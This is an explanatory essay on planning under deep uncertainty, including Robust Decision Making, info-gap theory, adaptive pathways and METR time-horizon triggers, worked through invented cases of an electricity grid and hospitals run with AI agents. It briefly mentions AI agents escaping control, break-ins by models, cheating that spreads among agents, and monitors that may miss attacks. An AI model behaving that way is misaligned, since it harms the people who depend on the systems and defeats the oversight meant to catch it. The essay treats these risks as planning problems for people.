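| Policy | Agents are reliable | Agents err together | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Human approval | 30 | 20 | 0 |
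| Staged use | 80 | 40 | −20 |

Suppose the company's analysts put the probabilities of the three futures at 90%, 9% and 1%. To find a policy's expected value, they multiply each net benefit by its probability and add the results. For free use, this gives

0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × (−200) = 89.8

Staged use comes to 75.4 and human approval to 28.8, so by this measure the company should let its agents act freely.

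The 1% figure is the weak point because nobody has the records to support it. Even Anthropic's searches of its own logs gave very different rates for break-ins by its models.

Under maximin, which needs no probabilities, the company chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −200 for free use, 0 for human approval and −20 for staged use, so the company chooses human approval. But maximin ignores everything except the worst case, so the company would still choose human approval if staged use earned £80 billion a year with reliable agents.

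Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. If the agents turn out to be reliable, the best policy earns 100 and human approval earns 30, so its regret is 70. The company works out the largest regret for each policy and chooses the policy for which it is smallest:

| Policy | Agents are reliable | Agents err together | Loss of control | Largest regret |
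|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Human approval | 70 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Staged use | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

This time the answer is staged use. The same nine figures have now supported all three policies.

The Laplace rule treats the futures as equally likely, which gives average results of 33.3 for staged use, 16.7 for human approval and −26.7 for free use. The Hurwicz rule averages only the best and worst results of each policy, with a weight on the best result that reflects how optimistic the company is. The company would choose human approval if that weight is below about 29%, staged use if it is between about 29% and 90%, and free use if it is above about 90%.

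The company may learn more by asking how high the probability of losing control would have to be before its choice changed. Suppose the chance that agents err together stays at 9%, the chance of losing control is p, and the rest goes to the reliable future. The expected values are then

Free use: 92.8 − 300p

Staged use: 76.4 − 100p

Human approval: 29.1 − 30p

Free use has the highest expected value when p is below 8.2%, staged use when p is between 8.2% and about 68%, and human approval when p is higher. Two engineers who put p at 1% and 5% therefore don't need to agree on it, because both should favour free use. If the second engineer instead puts p at 12%, the two should favour different policies, but the company can still see what a compromise would cost. Compared with free use, staged use has an expected loss of £14.4 million a year by the first engineer's estimate and an expected gain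 of £7.6 million by the second's.

If the loss is uncertain enough, its size also matters more than its probability. At a 1% chance of losing control, free use stops being the best policy once the loss exceeds £1,640 million. A long blackout across a large region could easily cost more than that, so estimating the loss may be more useful than arguing about whether the chance is 1% or 2%.

### How Robust Decision Making works

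All of these rules require a finished table. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that philosophers' decision theory usually starts from such a table, whereas much applied work on deep uncertainty is about how to build it. Someone has to think of the policies, divide the possible futures into groups, and work out what each policy would do in each group. The electricity company's table was complete from the start because the example is invented.

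Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, uses computer simulation to compare policies without agreed probabilities. It grew partly out of an argument about what simulations are good for. In 1982, as a British task force sailed to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to use their combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

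In 1993, Steven Bankes distinguished two kinds of model. One kind combines everything known about a system and, once tested, can be used as a substitute for it. The other, which he called exploratory, only shows what would follow from a given set of assumptions. No single run of an exploratory model deserves much trust, but thousands of runs can show which assumptions make a policy fail.

An RDM study begins by listing the uncertainties, the policy levers, the measures of performance and the relationships among them. For the electricity company, the uncertainties might include how often agents make mistakes, how many of them run on the same model, how quickly a fault spreads between systems, and how long crews take to switch to manual control. The policy levers are what the company can change, such as the agents' permissions, the isolation of its systems and the training of crews. The measures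 of performance might be yearly cost and hours of lost power. A computer model usually represents the relationships, calculating the cost and the lost hours from the levers and the uncertainties.

Analysts then simulate each policy in many possible futures, each with its own combination of values for the uncertain factors. They mark the runs in which a policy missed its goal, for example by leaving customers without power for more than ten hours in a year.

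The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search for the conditions under which a policy tends to fail. A common algorithm starts with a region that contains all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in what remains. After many trims, the region might contain only futures in which more than 70% of the agents run on one model and crews need over six hours to take over. This region is also a scenario, but analysts find it by searching for where the policy fails, whereas writers of narrative scenarios choose the important factors in advance.

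Two figures show how good a region is. Suppose staged use fails in 200 of its 1,000 runs, and the algorithm finds a region with 180 runs, 150 of which are failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that the region contains:

150 / 200 = 75%

Density is the share of runs in the region that are failures:

150 / 180 = 83%

Outside the region, only 50 of 820 runs (6%) fail. The analysts could trim the region further to raise the density, but they would probably lose coverage, and adding more conditions would make the scenario harder to explain to a board of directors. The 83% is a share of the runs that the analysts chose to make. It would be the chance of failure only if real futures were distributed in the same way as those runs.

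The last step is to improve the policy. The company might buy agents from a second supplier and hold monthly drills in manual operation, then run the revised policy through the same futures. If the new version fails somewhere else, for example because agents from the two suppliers give conflicting instructions, the process starts again. Analysts also search outside the original sample for futures in which the favoured policy would fail. Many revised policies include instructions for changing course later. The process rarely produces a single recommendation. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes the aim as getting people to agree on a decision even while they disagree about the assumptions behind it.

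### What a study looks like in practice

In 2000, an early climate study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. Their model contained thirty uncertain quantities, and they selected 1,611 combinations of values that fitted the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. The resulting projections of emissions for the middle of the 21st century still differed by up to a factor of ten. Similarly, a model of AI agents could reproduce the last two years perfectly and leave the next ten just as uncertain.

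Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, use this study to examine RDM philosophically. They recount how Robalino and Lempert narrowed the problem to the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and measured each policy by its regret. The combined policy could outperform taxes alone if energy users had varied preferences and if new technology became cheaper as it spread or users learned about it by adopting it. To show which probabilities would matter without first agreeing on them, Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was preferable at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that met these conditions.

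Helgeson describes a simpler case, in which Casey Brown and colleagues examined the reservoirs that supply Boston. The goal was at least a 95% chance of meeting all demand for water in any given year. Starting from the existing reservoirs, the team calculated which combinations of rainfall and temperature would push the system below 95%. This divided the possible climates into those too dry to meet the goal and those wet enough to meet it.

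Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the "too dry" group was, which is much easier than forecasting the region's weather in detail. But that group includes conditions under which the water system would be 94% reliable and others under which it would be 60% reliable, and those would have very different consequences for the city. The dividing line also applies only to Boston's existing reservoirs, so the team would have to redraw it if the city considered building another.

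Military planners have also tried these methods. Loeb (2005) criticised how the United States decided how many precision-guided weapons to buy. Planners predicted demand from a few specific war scenarios and did not make cost an integral part of the calculation, so they could not easily see how much extra effectiveness they got for their money across a range of possible wars.

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to the mix of weapons that American aircraft carry. RAND's analysts placed a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a scenario generator, which produced many thousands of possible twenty-year sequences of military campaigns. They first tested a broad range of purchasing strategies, then a smaller group that looked more robust. One of the strategies proved robust over a wide range of futures.

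Robustness depended on the rules for replacing used weapons after each campaign as well as on the mix of weapons in the stockpile. Two air forces that start the first war with identical stocks can enter the second with very different ones if they replace weapons under different rules. A comparison based on a single war would not have shown this difference. The electricity company could make a similar mistake if it tested staged use against only one incident, without considering how quickly it would restore the agents' permissions afterwards or whether its crews would still be exhausted when the next incident came.

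The munitions study was a proof of concept, and adoption has been slow. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (2019), Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues recommended RDM to the US Air Force after a workshop with its planners. The planners worried about whether suitable models existed, how accurate they were, and whether the service had enough people with the right skills. Three years later, Popper wrote that the American national security system still had no complete example of an analytical process built around robust decisions.

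There is also little evidence about whether RDM leads to better outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that researchers have studied how people use and perceive RDM tools, but the policies are supposed to work over decades, so nobody has been able to check their results. There is plenty of evidence that forecasts fail under deep uncertainty, but it does not show that RDM works better than other alternatives to forecasting.

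### Starting from one estimate

Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, keeps the planner's best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a policy stopped being good enough. Marchau and colleagues include it among the main approaches to deep uncertainty. In symbols, the robustness of a policy q is

ĥ(q, r) = max { h ≥ 0 : min R(q, u) ≥ r for all u in U(h, ũ) }

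Here ũ is the best estimate, and U(h, ũ) is the set of all values within a distance h of it. R(q, u) is the result of policy q if the true value is u, and r is the lowest result the planner would accept. The policy's robustness is the largest h for which the worst result in the set is still at least r.

Suppose the electricity company estimates the chance of losing control at 1% and needs an expected benefit of at least £60 million a year. Free use meets this requirement until the chance reaches 10.9%, so its robustness is 9.9 percentage points. Staged use meets it until 16.4%, a robustness of 15.4 points. Human approval cannot meet it at all. The company should therefore choose staged use.

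The most robust policy depends heavily on how much the company requires. It is free use for requirements above £68.2 million, staged use for those between £8.8 million and £68.2 million, and human approval for those below £8.8 million. If the company needs £80 million, for example, staged use falls short even if the original estimate is correct, while free use has a robustness of 3.3 points. If it only needs to avoid an expected loss, human approval meets that requirement at every possible value.

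Robust satisficing means choosing the option that will produce a good-enough result under the widest set of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as a standard of rational choice for when trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) applied info-gap theory to defence budgets and concluded that robust satisficing will usually be preferable to maximising expected utility when the likelihood and outcome of a war are extremely uncertain. They also found that seeking robustness means spending more on some kinds of defence and less on others.

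The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory searches only around one estimate, which under severe uncertainty may be little better than a guess and far from the truth. For example, suppose policy X is inadequate only if the chance of losing control is between 2% and 3%, while policy Y is inadequate whenever it is above 10%. Starting from an estimate of 1%, X has a robustness of one percentage point and Y has nine. Info-gap analysis therefore ranks Y above X, although X is adequate over almost the whole range of possible probabilities. Sniedovich also argues that the info-gap formula is a form of maximin restricted to the neighbourhood of the estimate, and the formula's minimisation step supports him.

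A defender can reply that small errors deserve more attention than large ones if the estimate is reasonably good. That is fair for some uncertainties, such as how long the company's crews take, because the company can time them in drills and the average will probably be wrong by minutes or an hour. No comparable measurement exists for the chance of losing control of the agents, so the search has no reliable estimate to start from. Sniedovich's objection is hard to answer in that case, and RDM is the safer method because it spreads its runs over the whole range.

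### Should planners assign probabilities anyway?

Some philosophers and economists think that planners should assign probabilities no matter how poor the evidence is. On climate policy, for example, the philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but he still advises governments to use expected value and to "do your best with probabilities and values", as Mogensen and Thorstad report.

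A strong argument for stating probabilities is that people who refuse to do so still have to choose, and their choices can imply some very odd probabilities. If the electricity company follows maximin and chooses human approval over staged use, it makes the choice that someone maximizing expected value would make only if the chance of losing control were above 68%. Hardly anyone believes the chance is that high, and stating a probability would at least expose the problem.

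The company can also use probabilities and still be cautious. Economists usually recommend maximising expected utility, where "utility" means how good or bad a result is for the decision-maker. If a £200 million loss would bankrupt the company, that loss may be far more than twice as bad as a £100 million gain is good, and the calculation can reflect this.

The main objection to relying on a planner's single best guess is that the policy that looks best under it may be terrible under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Planners can instead work with a set of probabilities. Philosophers call these imprecise probabilities and sometimes compare the set to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion and the evidence cannot show who is right. In a related practice, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports likelihoods as ranges, together with one of five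 levels of confidence.

Suppose the company's evidence is compatible with any chance of losing control between 0.1% and 20%. One rule permits any policy that is best for at least one member of the committee, so it allows both free use and staged use. A stricter rule permits only a policy that is best for every member, and no policy meets that standard. A third rule chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. These lowest values occur at a 20% chance of losing control and are 32.8 for free use, 56.4 for staged use and 23.1 for human approval, so the company chooses staged use. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give too much power to one or two members of the committee, often those with the most extreme opinions.

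Robust satisficing considers the whole committee, because the company chooses the policy that is good enough for the largest share of committee members. But that share is hard to define. The same problem arises with Martin Starr's domain criterion, a related rule under which the company chooses the policy that is best for the largest share. Free use is best from 0.1% to 8.2%, and staged use is best from 8.2% to 20%. If every percentage point counts equally, the company chooses staged use, which is best over 59% of the range. If every doubling counts equally, it chooses free use, which is best over 6.4 of the range's about 7.6 doublings, or 83%. Both ways of counting are reasonable, and people often use doublings for risks that might differ by orders of magnitude.

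Choosing how to count is very close to assigning probabilities to the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad take this problem seriously because of an old argument by the statistician Leonard Savage. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the right figure is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 15%, then overall it puts the chance of losing control at 8%, which is the kind of exact probability that robust satisficing was supposed to avoid.

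One possible reply is that no member of the committee is right. Perhaps the proper response to vague evidence is an equally vague opinion, and the size of a group of members does not measure how likely it is to contain the truth. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest this reply but are unsure how many people it will persuade. They note that writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct figure. The reply also fails for the more common form of RDM, in which analysts count futures instead of probabilities. Exactly one future will happen, so counting each equally looks very much like treating them as equally likely.

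Mogensen and Thorstad still see some merit in robust satisficing, which they defend by analogy with voting. The domain criterion resembles an ordinary election, in which each committee member votes for one favourite. Suppose 60% prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. If someone proposes a second combination with slightly larger subsidies, the 60% may split evenly, and taxes alone will win with 40%. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each member can vote for every acceptable option, so similar policies do not take votes from one another. This matters a great deal in policy analysis, where anyone can turn one option into several by varying the details.

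The advantage holds only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning, such as an expected benefit of at least £60 million. RDM analysts usually define it through regret, which can change when someone adds an option. The electricity company might, for example, consider building a power station with no computers. It would lose £50 million if agents were reliable, break even if they erred together, and earn £80 million in a loss of control by supplying neighbouring regions. The company rejects this option because its largest regret is £150 million. But considering it raises the best possible result in a loss of control from zero to £80 million. The largest regret of staged use therefore rises from £20 million to £100 million, while that of human approval rises only from £70 million to £80 million. Minimax regret now favours human approval over staged use, although the only change was the addition of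 an option that the company rejects.

A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better than regret does. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that an unavoidable runaway greenhouse effect would still be a catastrophe, even though no policy could have done better. Popper, who favours regret, acknowledges that a policy with zero regret can still have a bad outcome. The case for regret is that officials want to avoid decisions that will look foolish in hindsight. That concern is real, but it is a poor reason to make an electricity company's use of agents depend on a rejected option. For risks such as loss of control, Mogensen and Thorstad's argument is stronger. They don't claim that robust satisficing is the best method overall, since some other voting method might be better.

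The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to, because someone who distrusts precise probabilities can still use the switching points at 8.2% and 68%, which come from an ordinary expected-value calculation. If all the plausible probabilities lie on one side of a switching point, the dispute doesn't affect the choice. If they lie on both sides, as in the range from 0.1% to 20%, the company can compare the costs of being wrong. Staged use would give up at most £16.2 million a year in expected value compared with the best policy, and free use at most £23.6 million. This comparison favours staged use, but by less than a possible £200 million loss might suggest.

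The company should also use probabilities wherever it has a basis for them. After a year of operation, it will know how often its agents make routine mistakes, and treating that rate as unknown would discard good evidence. It can then use a wide range of probabilities only for loss of control.

### Where judgement comes back in

Planners using any of these methods must still decide what to measure. The company gives all its figures in pounds and counts a pound lost by shareholders the same as a pound lost by a household. If the board compared hours without power in the worst-affected district, human approval might look much better. An average over the whole region could hide the fact that one hospital had no electricity for two days.

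Setting thresholds also requires judgement, because the simulation cannot determine how much loss a company can tolerate. A company that can tolerate a loss of £20 million would find both staged use and human approval acceptable in all three futures, and could choose staged use because that option earns more in two of them. If the company could not tolerate any loss, only human approval would be acceptable.

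Analysts also choose which futures to model, and rules that average or count runs are sensitive to how many of each kind they include. If the company's team modelled eleven versions of the reliable future and one each of the others, with the same net benefits as before, free use would have the highest simple average. With ten versions, free use and staged use would tie. Popper warns that people can game a decision process by adding redundant data and model runs until they drown out other views, so an offer from a supplier of agents to pay for more runs would deserve scrutiny.

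Looking only at the worst case avoids this problem, but adding a single new future can then change the answer. Staged use has a small regret in a loss of control only because the example assumes that isolation limits the damage. If isolation failed and the loss were more than £70 million instead of £20 million, minimax regret would favour human approval. An engineer who can test whether the isolation works may therefore help the company more than an expert who can refine the 1% estimate.

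A factor that nobody thought of will be missing from every run, just as it would be from every written scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad say RDM reduces this danger by encouraging participants to propose new futures and policies as they go, though some ignorance will always remain. People can easily forget this when there are many runs. A director who would question five written scenarios may accept a chart of 10,000 runs, even though the same few people chose the factors for both.

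Organisations also lose information as it moves up to senior leaders. Popper uses Herbert Simon's term "uncertainty absorption" for cases where junior staff know how shaky a finding is but senior leaders see only a confident summary. RDM studies can help if leaders receive the trade-offs and can examine the assumptions behind them, but not if someone reduces the study to one line stating that staged use is robust.

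### No full study of AI agents yet

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of AI agents by late 2026, although the idea is several years old. *Model Based Policy Analysis Under Deep Uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk, introduced policy researchers to these simulation methods, and *Rebooting AI Governance* proposed using them for AI policy. Another project, MTAIR, planned to turn a map of hypotheses about AI into a model that would estimate, for example, the probability of transformative AI by a given date. An RDM study could use much of the same map to look instead for the conditions under which a policy fails.

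The biggest obstacle is that nobody has equations for a few thousand interacting agents as good as those engineers have for reservoirs and power lines. A modeller could start from the experiments on agent teams, for example by using Vaid's results on cheating among neighbouring agents to set a first range for how easily bad behaviour spreads. The range would have to be wide, because new AI models may behave differently. If several institutes relied on the same simulation model, they would also share its mistakes.

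A smaller study is already possible. Leftwich and colleagues advised the Air Force to begin with one timely investment decision and a mostly qualitative analysis, because models of new technologies such as AI might not exist. They thought a team could finish in 8 to 12 months, using conceptual models where it lacked numerical ones. The electricity company could ask engineers, grid operators and security staff to judge its three policies in thirty or forty futures, note where each fails, and look for what the failures have in common. That would be too few futures for meaningful coverage and density figures, but the company might well discover that staged use fails whenever the crews and the agents depend on the same communications network.

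## Policies that change when warning signs appear

An electricity company that gives AI agents more freedom in stages needs to know what would make it stop expanding that freedom. If it decides this only after something goes wrong, its managers will be arguing about the evidence while the problem spreads. An adaptive policy includes these decisions from the start. Planners choose signposts, which indicate whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and triggers, which are the signpost values at which a prepared change begins. This works only if warnings are trustworthy and come early enough to act on, and AI agents make both conditions hard to meet.

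### Finding what a plan depends on

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND set out Assumption-Based Planning in 1993, in work for the US Army. The method starts from an existing plan. Planners list its assumptions, including unwritten ones, and look for those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Marchau and colleagues explain that an assumption is load-bearing if the plan would miss its objectives without it, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it false during the plan's lifetime.

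Suppose a health ministry plans to let agents schedule operations in every hospital, with human inspectors auditing them once a year. The plan assumes that hospitals will still perform operations and that inspectors can work out from the logs what the agents did. Both assumptions are load-bearing, because the plan would fail if either were false. The first is hardly vulnerable, but a new generation of agents could make the second false within months.

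For each assumption of this kind, the planners choose a signpost, shaping actions and hedging actions. For the signpost, the ministry could plant known errors in the logs and record what share the inspectors find. It could also require suppliers to keep readable logs, a shaping action that makes the assumption less likely to fail. Keeping enough staff who can schedule operations by hand is a hedging action, which limits the damage if the assumption fails anyway.

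A small team can do all this without a simulation. But people rarely notice an assumption that the whole team shares, so it helps to go through the plan's actions one by one and ask what would have to be true for each to make sense. The method also doesn't include thresholds or responses for its signposts, so if the inspectors' score falls from 95% to 80%, the ministry still has to decide whether to act and what to do.

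### Fixing the response in advance

Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which Warren Walker and colleagues first outlined in 2001, fills that gap. Marchau and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The planners first define success as keeping Schiphol's market share while reducing noise and other harm to its neighbours. They then draw up an initial plan, in which Schiphol would use its runways more efficiently, insulate nearby houses, and design a new runway and terminal without building either.

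Next they protect the plan against what could go wrong. The airline KLM accounts for more than half of Schiphol's flights and might move many of them to Paris. Schiphol can hedge by attracting other airlines, and it can try to shape KLM's decision by building a close working relationship. The planners look for opportunities as well as dangers, such as a rise in passengers who put together their own connecting flights. Finally they choose signposts, triggers and responses, including these:

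| What Schiphol watches | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that KLM and Air France move elsewhere | 25% | Bring in more airlines |
| | 50% | Convert the terminal for passengers who start or end their journey in Amsterdam |
| | 80% | Rethink the whole plan |
| People affected by noise | Up 2% | Insulate more houses |
| | Up 5% | Limit the number of flights |
| | Up 7.5% | Rethink the whole plan |
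| Days with crosswinds | More than 50 a year, two years running | Start building the new runway |

The figures are only illustrative. Most of the signposts have several triggers, so a small change leads to a small response, and planners rethink the whole plan only when its basic assumptions have failed. Marchau and colleagues admit that an adaptive plan may cost more than a fixed one if nothing ever sets off a trigger. Monitoring can be complicated and expensive, and politicians may resist committing in advance.

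The crosswind trigger could also come too late. Schiphol would start building only after two bad years, and a runway takes years to build, so the airport could be short of capacity for most of a decade. A trigger has to come early enough for the response to be finished before the problem arrives.

### Mapping what can follow what

Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, published by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in 2013, sets out a method for planning the order of policies over a long period. Analysts work out the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its objectives, called its tipping point, and then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. For example, engineers designed the Maeslant barrier, a pair of gates that protects Rotterdam from storm surges, to cope with about 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. Experts can agree on that limit even if they disagree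 about when the sea will reach it, which would take 100 years at 5 millimetres a year and 50 years at 10 millimetres a year.

The analysts then ask which policies could replace each one at its tipping point. They draw the possible sequences like a map of an underground railway, with a line for each policy and interchanges where planners can switch. For the ministry's hospital agents, an invented map might contain these policies:

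| Policy | Stops working when | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit by inspectors | Inspectors find fewer than 90% of planted errors | Automated monitoring, narrow access or manual scheduling |
| Automated monitoring | Monitors catch fewer than 90% of staged break-in attempts | Narrow access or manual scheduling |
| Narrow access for agents | Agents cause serious harm even within their limits | Manual scheduling |
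| Manual scheduling | Too few trained staff remain | Nothing |

Every route can end in manual scheduling, but that option will disappear early if hospitals lay off their trained schedulers. A ministry that looked only at its present policy would see the layoffs as a saving.

The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and secures its fresh water, is the best-known real example of this kind of planning. In 2008 a government committee proposed raising the IJsselmeer, a large lake that drains into the sea, by up to 1.5 metres so that it could keep draining as the sea rose. The programme's 2014 strategy instead keeps the lake's average winter level unchanged until 2050, using pumps as needed, and leaves open a smaller rise after that. The country thus avoided rebuilding the whole shoreline for a sea level that may arrive much later than feared.

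The obvious signpost is the sea level at the Dutch coast, but wind and tides move it so much that an acceleration in its rise can take decades to confirm, so the programme's experts also watch for earlier signs, such as research on ice sheets. In the 2010s, new studies suggested that Antarctica might lose ice much faster than scientists had thought, and in 2019 the government started a national research programme on sea-level rise. The first six-yearly review, in 2020, adjusted some regional strategies but kept the main decisions.

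Up to that review, the signposts had changed what the Dutch studied far more than what they built. This may have been the right response, since the sea rises slowly enough to allow years of research. But the programme has not yet tested the hardest step, which is making an expensive change that many people oppose when a trigger is reached. The monitoring also lagged behind the plans. In 2019, five years after the strategies appeared, Marchau and colleagues noted that the programme's staff were still developing a monitoring system to match them.

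### What an open choice is worth

Keeping designs for an unbuilt runway or paying schedulers nobody needs today costs money. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed when such spending makes sense. If an action is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to learn more later, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

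Suppose the electricity company is thinking of closing its manual control rooms. It would gain £50 million if its agents prove reliable and lose £150 million if they don't, because the crews would be gone and nobody could replace their skills in time. The company puts the chance of reliable agents at 80%, so closing the rooms now is worth

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−150) = £10 million

Keeping them for good is worth nothing extra, so the company appears to have a reason to close them. But suppose another year of operation would show whether the agents are reliable. The company could then close the rooms only after good news, which is worth

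0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = £40 million

The £30 million difference is the most the company should pay to keep the rooms open for that year. Economists call this difference quasi-option value.

Both of the economists' conditions are necessary. If the year brings no useful evidence, the company will gain nothing and face the same gamble at the end. If the company could undo the closure at a total loss of only £10 million, closing now would be worth £38 million, and the extra year would be worth only £2 million.

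Banning AI agents until more is known, which people sometimes use this argument to support, may prevent the learning that makes waiting valuable. The company learns whether its agents are reliable by using them, so it has reason to prefer staged use with the crews still in place. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If agents would shorten hospital queues, some patients will die during the delay, and the ministry has to count those deaths as a harm of waiting.

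### How early the trigger must be

The Schiphol runway showed that a trigger must allow for preparation time. For an indicator that grows at a steady rate, planners can calculate how much. Suppose the indicator doubles every d months and would be dangerous at level H, and preparing for that level takes T months. During those months the indicator doubles T/d times, which multiplies it by 2^(T/d). The trigger h must therefore satisfy h × 2^(T/d) = H, which gives

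h = H / 2^(T/d)

The best-known indicator of this kind for AI is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model is expected to complete it half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

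The rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which GO-Science cites, amounts to about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months. Take 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, as a purely illustrative danger level, and suppose that preparation takes 12 months. The trigger is then

160 / 2^(12/3.1) ≈ 11 hours

AI had apparently passed that level by February 2026. If preparation took 24 months, the trigger would be about 45 minutes, which AI passed around the beginning of 2025, according to the same trend.

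The answer depends heavily on how quickly the length of task that leading models can complete doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. In the forum post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated 135 days, or about 4.4 months, for the year to that point. METR published further results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current task length at about one working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

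| Doubling time | Period | Trigger for 160 hours with 12 months' preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | March 2024 to February 2026 | 11 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 16 hours |
| 4.4 months | First part of 2025 | 25 hours |
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 49 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, today's models have passed every trigger in the table except the last. That trigger, 160 hours, is two doublings away, or about seven months at the current rate. Planners who need 12 months to prepare are therefore about five months late. They could shorten the preparation, for example by drafting emergency rules and ordering equipment now, or begin with whichever part of the response would help soonest.

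### How good the readings are

All these calculations treat the time horizon as a known number, but the 12-hour figure was very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubled every 3.1 months, models would have taken 15 months to reach 160 hours from 5.3 hours, but only four months from 66 hours. So planners in February 2026 could not tell whether AI had passed the 11-hour trigger.

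The test had too few long tasks, and from May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A government that had adopted the 49-hour trigger would have relied on a level the test could not reliably measure. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but it is hard to measure accurately how long people take on them, because few volunteers will spend weeks on one.

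The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every 3.1 months, a shift that large would make a warning based on them come almost four months too early or too late.

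A steady doubling also may not represent steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours includes almost three doublings in that easy stretch, so future doublings may take longer than 3.1 months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. A move from 80 hours to 160 could therefore be a small or a very large increase in what agents can do.

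### What task length leaves out

METR's original tasks were mostly well-defined problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer could score. METR timed people who had little background on each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. In other fields, METR found that AI performance grew at a similar rate but was at very different levels. It also found that AI did worse on messier tasks.

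Judgement is the largest gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents doing research work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Critics reply that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Success rates will also look poor, however much the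 agents improve, if staff mostly give them work at the limit of the agents' abilities. But those causes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The right measure depends on the danger. A ministry worried about agents replacing researchers should pay close attention to the internal figures, because research requires a lot of judgement. For break-ins, METR's tasks are probably the better guide, since an attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. Neither measure covers what agents are permitted to access. An agent with a one-hour horizon and access to every hospital's records could do more harm than one with a 100-hour horizon and no internet connection, so the ministry also needs a signpost for access.

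### Institutions that are slower than the indicator

Preparation time has to include every delay between a change in the world and the first useful action. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some releases. METR (2026) published its observations on one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, but they date from 23 September. Officials then have to read the result, agree on what it means and get approval to act. If these delays add three months to the 12 months of preparation, the trigger falls from 16 hours to 9, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

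Government routines are slower still. GO-Science did not publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025. At the 3.1-month doubling rate, that 17-month delay is long enough for a 45-fold increase. An indicator that doubles every 3.6 months would grow tenfold between yearly reviews. Individual experts have trouble keeping up too. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March she already considered her forecasts for software much too low.

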